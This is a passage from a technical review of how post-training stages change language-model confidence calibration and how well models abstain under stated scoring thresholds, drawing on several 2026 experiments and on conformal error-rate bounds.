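This is close to what pure rescaling would produce. The ratio of the two temperatures in each row suggests that preference optimisation raised the probabilities to a power of about 1.5 to 1.8. After temperature scaling, the two versions' calibration errors differed by at most 0.015, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones almost equally well.

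The supervised versions needed temperatures of 1.5 to 2.2, so they were overconfident before any preference optimisation. Supervised tuning apparently harms calibration more than the results for Mistral 7B suggest. But the comparison has no base versions, so it can't show how much supervised tuning sharpened the probabilities.

P(True) also held up on 1,000 short-answer questions. Its average AUROC across the four models was between 0.74 and 0.76 after supervised tuning, after preference optimisation and in the final release. The effect of tuning varied by model, though. AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 in OLMo 3 and fell from 0.70 to 0.66 in OLMo 2.

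Three of the final versions went through a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their overconfidence on the multiple-choice questions rose by another 0.009 to 0.033, much less than in the preference stage. Most of the sharpening after supervised tuning therefore came from the preference stage.

Moon's comparison has three main limits as evidence about RLHF. The preference stage for all four models used DPO or a similar direct method, with no separate reward model. The models also share much of their preference data, so they are closer to two independent cases than to four. Tülu 3 often gave most of its probability to tokens other than the option letters. Both of its versions put at least half their probability on the letters in only 125 of 500 questions. Restricting all four models to such questions left the average rise in overconfidence at 0.093.

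Rescaling is therefore better supported than erasure for preference optimisation, the stage most like RLHF, on multiple-choice questions. This result doesn't extend to entropy estimated from samples, which can stop being useful even when the exact probabilities keep their order.

### When every score rounds to 1

A second controlled comparison shows how much information a sharpened score can still contain. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of the instruct version of Qwen3 4B on the same questions, one with supervised tuning, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO used a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

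They measured confidence on seven tasks. For four classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For the other three, which covered arithmetic and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a version of P(True). The averages were:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
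|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both had a lower calibration error than the starting model, and GRPO's AUROC was essentially unchanged, although Xie and colleagues write in their summary that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". DPO's AUROC fell only slightly on average, largely because of arithmetic, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration errors to the rise in accuracy. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised tuning repaired its confidence better than the alternatives did, but can't show what the original reinforcement learning had destroyed.

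The results for TriviaQA are more informative. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. These are the upper six:

| Group, from lowest confidence | Starting model, confidence | Starting model, accuracy | Supervised, confidence | Supervised, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1.000 | 45.4% | 0.457 | 44.0% |
| Sixth | 1.000 | 59.5% | 0.644 | 63.8% |
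| Seventh | 1.000 | 73.8% | 0.784 | 81.3% |
| Eighth | 1.000 | 82.2% | 0.860 | 90.8% |
| Ninth | 1.000 | 91.2% | 0.906 | 95.8% |
| Tenth | 1.000 | 94.3% | 0.938 | 97.6% |

The starting model's confidence rounds to 1.000 in all six groups, but its accuracy rises from 45% to 94% across them. The differences in confidence that order the groups appear only beyond the third decimal place. Rounding to the nearest percent would lose this information, so an operator should store the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected verdicts at full precision.

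Poor scaling also makes thresholds hard to use. Xie and colleagues had the system look up documents whenever confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after supervised tuning. An abstention rule would have the same problem, because an operator who wanted the starting model to decline half of the questions would have to set the threshold extremely close to 1.

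Supervised tuning corrected the scale and also raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data labelled answers as right or wrong, so the model may have learned something new about which of its answers are likely to be right. The gain therefore doesn't prove that its old probabilities already contained a better signal. On the two-option tasks, fitting a temperature to the same labels would have separated the effect of rescaling from that of better ranking, because temperature can't change the ranking there.

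The DPO result is also a poor guide to RLHF. For arithmetic and trivia questions, the rejected reply in each training pair was an empty string, so DPO trained the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer. In RLHF, human raters usually compare two complete replies, and their preferences may depend on tone, length or apparent confidence.

DPO can still cause extreme sharpening even with sensible pairs. Its loss depends on how much training has raised the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one. The logarithm of that increase is multiplied by β, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.05. At that setting, the odds have to rise by a factor of about e⁴⁴ for the loss to correspond to 90% certainty about a preference. A one-word label has to absorb that whole increase in one or a few tokens, whereas a long reply can spread it over many.

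### Rewards for being right

RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are often both called "RL" in papers, but their effects can differ. Unlike some reward models, a verifiable reward doesn't favour a confident tone in itself, but it still encourages certainty.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer in proportion to its chance, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives its best guess, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving its best guess. As it does so, the probability that it gives an answer stops matching the probability that the answer is right.

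A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit this, but in Xie and colleagues' GRPO run the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one would increase by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty set effectively no limit.

Their GRPO model's assessments of its own trivia answers fit this account well, since training also rewarded it for correctly judging them "Yes" or "No". Its average confidence was 0.01 in the group of answers that were right 44% of the time and 0.96 in the next group, which was right 67% of the time. The starting model's confidence had jumped much too early, reaching 0.98 in a group that was right only 34% of the time. GRPO moved the jump to around 50%, where a model that always gives the more likely verdict should switch from "No" to "Yes". The AUROC on TriviaQA also rose from 0.829 to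 0.869, so this reward made confidence slightly more informative as well as more extreme.

When a model reasons at length, it matters where in the reply the software measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, one by GRPO with verifiable rewards, and one by on-policy distillation from the same stronger model.

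Their confidence score is high when one token is much more likely than the next few candidates. They computed it at the first token of the reply, before any reasoning, and again as an average over the finished reasoning. The early score should help a system decline hard problems before using computation on them. They tested the early score by measuring how well it separated problems the model solved by majority vote from those it didn't.

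For the finished reasoning, they compared a majority vote over all sampled answers with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The results below are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
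| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse than chance on all four sets at predicting which problems it would solve. It tended to be more confident on problems it failed to solve. Declining the problems it was least confident about would have removed more solvable ones than declining the same number at random.

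Neither erasure nor rescaling describes this result well. If the information were gone, the AUROC would be near 0.5. Instead it is 0.32, which becomes 0.68 when the operator reverses the score, higher than any other version achieved. Training also changed the order of the scores, which rescaling would have preserved. This may be because the first token mostly reflects how fixed the model's opening phrase is, and that phrase may vary with the type of problem. An operator could use the reversed score only after confirming the reversal on labelled problems like those in use.

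Confidence measured over the finished reasoning was useful only after reinforcement learning, when it raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that right and wrong attempts had almost the same confidence at the beginning and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of the reasoning improved the average slightly more, with a best result of 63.5%. Confidence was good enough for discarding weak attempts but not for choosing the best one, since the single most confident attempt did no better than an ordinary majority vote (56.9% compared with 57.4%).

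These gains come from choosing among several answers to the same problem, so they don't show that the score is good for abstention, which requires ranking answers to different problems. A score could be highest for the best attempt at every problem and still be high on all the problems that the model can't solve. The study also had no version with RLHF, and all three versions started from an already tuned instruct model.

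The probability of the final answer can also become uninformative. Moon tested two reasoning models from the OLMo 3 family on trivia and questions about obscure people and things. The average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer had an AUROC of 0.45 for one model on 100 questions and 0.55 for the other on 200 questions. The same kind of score from the family's base model had an AUROC of 0.89 on both sets.

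This is the strongest sign of erasure in any of these studies, but the comparison is confounded by differences in how the models answered. The base model gave short answers after seeing worked examples, while the reasoning models wrote at length first. A reasoning model has usually stated its answer before it writes the final version, so it may give the last few tokens probabilities near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The useful uncertainty may appear earlier, where the model chose between approaches. The small samples also make the estimates imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.59 for the first model.

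Answer probabilities can also remain useful after a model is trained on correctness. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the probabilities still ranked answers fairly well when stated confidence did not. An operator should test the probabilities at several places in a reasoning model's reply before concluding that they contain no information.

### What a decisive test would need

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of reward-model RLHF and measure both exact probabilities and sampled entropy before and after it. Such a test would apply the same supervised tuning to one base model, then train separate copies of the result with RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Repeating each type of training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

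Every version of the model should score the same fixed set of candidate answers. If each version scores only its own answers, its AUROC can change because the answers changed, even if its probabilities would have ranked the old answers equally well. Researchers would also need to test each version in both chat and plain-text formats, since the format alone can affect confidence.

To test for sharpening, researchers could plot the log-odds between pairs of answers after RLHF against the log-odds before it. If RLHF only rescaled the probabilities, all the points would lie on a straight line through zero. In the cubing example, the line has a slope of 3, so the log-odds for a probability of 0.90 rise from 2.20 to 6.59. Scatter around the line measures how much the reward reordered the answers, and researchers could check whether it correlates with style, length or the user's stated opinion.

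To test for erasure, an operator could fit two classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct, one using only the tuned model's probabilities and the other also using the base model's. If the second classifier predicts better on new questions, tuning removed or hid information that the operator could have used. If it does no better, the tuned model's probabilities are enough for those questions once the operator has corrected their scale.

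The test should include both open and multiple-choice questions, with 10 samples per question in one condition and several hundred in another. If RLHF only rescales the probabilities, sampled entropy should recover some of its usefulness as the number of samples grows, because rare alternative answers will eventually appear. If exact probabilities still rank answers well while ten samples show no variation, operators who can see token probabilities should use those probabilities after RLHF, and operators who can see only text would need another signal.

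## Do models abstain when a stated threshold says they should?

An uncertainty signal prevents errors only if something acts on it. An operator can state a threshold in the prompt and leave the decision to the model, or compute a signal such as P(True) and apply the threshold outside the model.

Letting the model decide when to abstain takes one prompt and no labelled data. But in tests so far, small open models have barely changed their behavior when the stated threshold changed, and stronger models have adjusted in the right direction but still answered too often. A threshold applied outside the model gives the operator more control if they have labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask.

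### A scoring rule in the prompt

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model how its reply will be scored. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, answering scores p on average, which is better than abstaining only when p exceeds t.

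Suppose t is 0.75 and the model has a 60% chance of being right. Answering earns 0.60 on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so the model should abstain. This is Chow's reject rule with a penalty of 1 − t for declining. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these scores into those of the exam with threshold t described earlier, in which an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, or 3 here.

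Most benchmarks in effect set t to zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. A model that guesses can therefore rank above a more careful one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but when the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

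### How frontier models respond

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, stating the rule with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as t rose, so they reacted to the stated stakes.

The table gives average scores at t = 0.5 on the penalty scale, where a wrong answer loses 1 point and always abstaining scores 0. For the last column, the model wrote two replies and judged whether they were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't.

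| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and all four did better than they would have by always abstaining. But they were still far from declining only the questions they would have answered incorrectly. GPT-5 answered half of the questions correctly when told never to abstain, so it would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.18 if it had answered only those.

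At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by declining every question. The average score on the penalty scale equals

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t) / (1 − t),

so a negative score means that accuracy on the answered questions was below t. Told to answer only when they were more than 90% likely to be right, the models were right on less than 90% of the questions they chose to answer.

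The consistency check is a crude version of entropy-based abstention that uses two samples and makes the decision outside the original reply. It improved the scores of all four models at every threshold. But it lowered ordinary accuracy when the prompt didn't state the rule, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard has a reason to leave it out.

These results don't show why the models answered too often. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or estimated them well and failed to compare them with t.

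### Naming the abstention reply

Moon tried to separate these explanations. To follow a stated threshold, a model must treat abstaining as an option, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. An instruction that only tells the model how to abstain can raise the abstention rate without affecting the estimate or the comparison.

The tests used 12 versions of the four small open models from the training-stage comparison, taken after supervised tuning, after preference optimisation and at final release. Half the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The plain prompt included the rule from Kalai and colleagues. A second prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

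That line raised the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should not lower abstention, but it did so by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points with the plain prompt. The table shows the abstention rates of the final versions and of three other open models.

| Model | Plain rule, t = 0.5 | Plain rule, t = 0.9 | With the line, t = 0.5 | With the line, t = 0.9 |
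|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The models that already declined over 90% of the questions had little scope to abstain more. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 could have abstained much more often, but their abstention rates also hardly rose.

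Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as point penalties gave an abstention rate of 24%, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%.

The plain prompt also led to inconsistent decisions. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5 because it estimates its chance of being right at below 50%, it should also decline that question at t = 0.9. Moon found that models broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% with one version. Some of these reversals may not be mistakes, because the stated threshold might itself change a model's estimate of its chances.

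With the extra line, decisions were nearly consistent, so a model that declined almost everything may still have been following the rule. If it gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, the rule would have it decline almost everything at every threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, and when forced to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time. But when Moon asked the same model for its confidence, it stated at least 90% for 93% of its answers, so its decisions and its stated confidence can't both reflect the same belief.

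With the plain rule at t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, though scores improved after preference optimisation in all four families. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, did much better, scoring 0.33 on the penalty scale. It was good at selecting which questions to decline, but how often it declined hardly changed with the operator's threshold, staying between 36% and 40% at all three settings.

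### Supplying the probability

A model can fail the test above because it misjudges how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon removed that difficulty by stating the probability in the prompt. Moon showed the model its own earlier answer to a question, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% probability of being correct, gave it the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model then only had to compare two numbers.

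At a supplied probability of 70%, the model should answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. At 40% it should abstain in both cases, and at 95% it should answer in both. Moon measured how much the model's probability of answering fell when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, using supplied probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 85%, where the right decision changes. Moon then subtracted the average fall at 20, 40 and 95%, where the right decision stays the same, to remove any general effect of the wording. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold.

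The 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model could score well below 1 because its decisions change gradually around the threshold instead of jumping, but even a model whose decisions change fairly gradually would score about 0.22.

The result is clearest for OLMo 3, which relied mostly on the supplied probability. Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to that probability, so for them the test doesn't fully remove the problem of misjudged chances. The models did somewhat better when Moon posed the same choice in the abstract, without a question or an answer, and their average score rose to 0.182.

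When given a probability to compare with the threshold, Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. Yet raising the threshold increased their abstention on real questions by only about 3 points. Evidently, a model that can compare a supplied probability with a threshold can't necessarily do the same with its own uncertainty.

Larger models have responded more to stated thresholds, according to Moon's summary of earlier work. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues, they abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, and in one model confidence causally affected abstention. But GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, where it should have answered almost any question for which it had a reasonable guess.

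### Payoffs and principles in the prompt

Zong and colleagues got better results with a longer prompt. In their method, I-CALM, they ask the model for its confidence, state the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and add principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The model itself decides whether to answer.

In the main test, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.4. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when p exceeds 0.7.

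To check whether the model abstained on the right questions, the researchers asked for its best guess after each abstention. Their score is the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers given, minus 1. A model that abstains at random scores 0, and one that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers on PopQA and gave 80.8% of its right ones, for a score of 0.444.

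Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with the outside threshold on stated confidence described earlier, set to answer the same share of questions. I-CALM did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, and its average score over the three models was 28.7% higher. The outside threshold did slightly better on GPT-5 mini, with a score of 0.482 and an error rate of 32.3%, compared with an error rate of 35.5% for I-CALM. This comparison is the best evidence for letting the model decide, because the outside threshold had the advantage that it could match any coverage exactly.

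A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a much less predictable effect. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 answered 0.2%. Moon's extra line had a similar effect.

However, I-CALM's success doesn't show that GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs. It answered 56.4% of the questions and was right on 64.5% of those, which is below the break-even accuracy of 70%. Its average payoff per question was

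0.564 × (0.645 − 0.355) + 0.436 × 0.4 = 0.34.

Declining every question would have earned 0.40, so GPT-5 mini was too willing to answer, even though its abstentions removed most of its errors. Kalai and colleagues' models were also too willing to answer at high thresholds.

Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining affected behaviour more than the other parts of the prompt. Moon notes that it also had a far greater effect than the size of the error penalty. A model that maximised its expected payoff would respond to both the reward and the penalty. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 in the example above moves the break-even probability from 0.70 to 0.85, so it should make the model much more cautious. Moon suggests that the model responds to whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all, not to the size of the reward. That would explain why I-CALM can improve a model's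 choices even though changing t has so little effect.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. According to Moon's summary, the models hardly changed how often they abstained as the stated penalties rose, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models did not act on.

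### Applying the threshold outside the model

An outside threshold guarantees that a stricter setting never leads to more answers, but the score may not improve, because the signal may be badly scaled or rank answers poorly.

Moon tested a threshold applied outside the model, to P(True). The model must answer every question, and the system then computes P(True) for each answer. Raw P(True) values are too high to compare with t, so Moon recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from P(True) to the share of answers that are right. For example, if answers with a P(True) of about 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, the function converts 0.95 to 0.60. The system gives an answer only when its converted value exceeds t.

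P(True) must be recalibrated before a threshold is applied to it. A threshold of 0.75 on raw P(True) scored 0.650 on the scale where abstaining earns 0.75, which is worse than declining every question. The results below compare the outside threshold, after recalibration on labelled questions of the same kind, with the prompt that names "I abstain". The gain is the average score minus the score for always abstaining, on the scale where a right answer earns 1.

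| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, outside | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, outside | Gain, prompt | Gain, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At t = 0.5, the outside threshold was clearly better overall, and better with each of the 12 versions. Most of the gain came from answering more questions. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between the questions the prompted models chose to answer and the same number of questions ranked highest by P(True), so the models chose about as well as P(True) but answered far too few. At 0.75, the difference between the two methods was too small to be sure of. At 0.9, there was little to gain because these models were rarely 90% likely to be right about any question in the set.

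The method can fail when the labelled questions differ from the ones in use. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.071 below the prompt that names "I abstain". It also scored below always abstaining. This is probably because a given P(True) corresponds to lower accuracy on PopQA's obscure questions than on TriviaQA's, which made the converted values too high. When P(True) was recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but still beat the prompt by 0.104 at t = 0.5.

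A few hundred suitable labels seem to provide most of the benefit of recalibration. With the final version of OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, recalibrating on 100 training questions from TriviaQA gave a score of −0.042 on the penalty scale, slightly worse than always abstaining. The score rose to 0.023 with 200 questions and 0.036 with all 2,540. Each answer also requires one additional query.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

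Prompting may fail because nothing in a model's training connected the threshold with the decision to answer. Moon therefore tuned OLMo 3 on examples that stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and used the recalibrated P(True) to determine whether the model should answer. The tuned model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. A lower threshold should lead to more answers, but at 0.3, which was not in the training examples, the model answered only 17%.

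Training on four thresholds largely corrected this. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions were inconsistent on only 0.1% of questions. At 0.75 it still did no better than always abstaining. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question also raised the share it answered at 0.75 to 93%, so an operator who trained a model this way would have to test it with every prompt they planned to use.

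The result may depend on the model. The two-threshold training improved Qwen2.5 7B's score at t = 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088. Moon also cites *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, who trained a separate model for each penalty. These models beat an outside threshold when penalties were high. A service with one fixed threshold could reasonably try such training, but one that needs different thresholds for drug doses and film trivia would have to maintain several models.

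### Bounding the error rate

An operator may have a fixed limit on errors, such as 15% of the answers that users see. Labelled questions can turn any signal into a rule that respects this limit with high probability. *COIN* (2025) is one of several methods that do so with the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard limit on an unknown proportion. The steps are:

1. The operator collects labelled questions that resemble those in use, has the model answer them, and records the signal and whether each answer is right.
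2. For each candidate threshold, the software counts the answers that the system would accept, n, and the wrong ones among them, e.
3. It computes the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with these counts.
4. It keeps the thresholds for which this rate is within the operator's limit and chooses the one that accepts the most answers.

The rate in step 3 is the value U at which the chance of seeing e errors or fewer would be only δ:

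Σₖ₌₀ᵉ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ.

For a single threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is below U with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound depends on the number of accepted answers as follows:

| Accepted answers | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 12% |

A short record gives limited assurance, even if it has no errors. The operator needs 59 accepted answers without an error to establish a 5% limit on the error rate.

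Without a confidence bound, if the operator picks the threshold at which the observed error rate is 15%, the true rate is about as likely to be above 15% as below it. Searching for the most permissive threshold makes it more likely to be above. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compared several methods at a target of 15% over repeated splits of the data. Methods that ignored the uncertainty in the labelled sample missed the target in 61 to 93% of cases. Methods with a confidence bound kept the error rate below the target but accepted substantially fewer answers. The paper's own method accepted a share of answers about 7 percentage points higher than the Clopper–Pearson method did, but its guarantee is only approximate when the labelled sample is small.

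The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future questions are exchangeable, meaning they could have come in any order from the same source, so it does not cover a case like Moon's move from TriviaQA to PopQA. It also assumes that the labels are correct. It applies only to the average over all accepted answers, so a system could meet a 15% error limit overall and still be wrong on half of its answers about medicine if those were rare enough.

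Trying many thresholds also makes the bound less reliable. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be much greater, and the search favours thresholds that happened to look good. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, a 2026 study of a system that checks claims about left and right, claims no formal guarantee because it scans thresholds this way. An operator who wants a guarantee can choose the threshold on half of the labelled questions and compute the bound on the other half.

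The bound holds for a poor signal as well as a good one, but a poor signal lets the system answer fewer questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 labelled questions and the operator's limit is 15%. With a good signal, the 600 highest-ranked answers might include 72 errors. The upper bound is then 14.4%, so the system can answer 60% of the questions. With a weak signal, the top 600 might include 150 errors, and the operator might have to restrict the system to the top 100, with 8 errors and a bound of 14%, and decline the other 90%. If no threshold passes, the system has to decline everything, which can easily happen with entropy when a model repeats its errors.

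A limit on the error rate also differs from a threshold on each answer. Suppose a system accepts 100 answers that are each 95% likely to be right and 100 that are each 65% likely. Its expected error rate is 20%, which meets a 20% limit, but under Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.8 it should decline the second hundred. An operator who knows how bad a refusal is compared with an error should therefore apply a threshold to recalibrated probabilities, and one who has promised users a maximum error rate should use the limit on the error rate.
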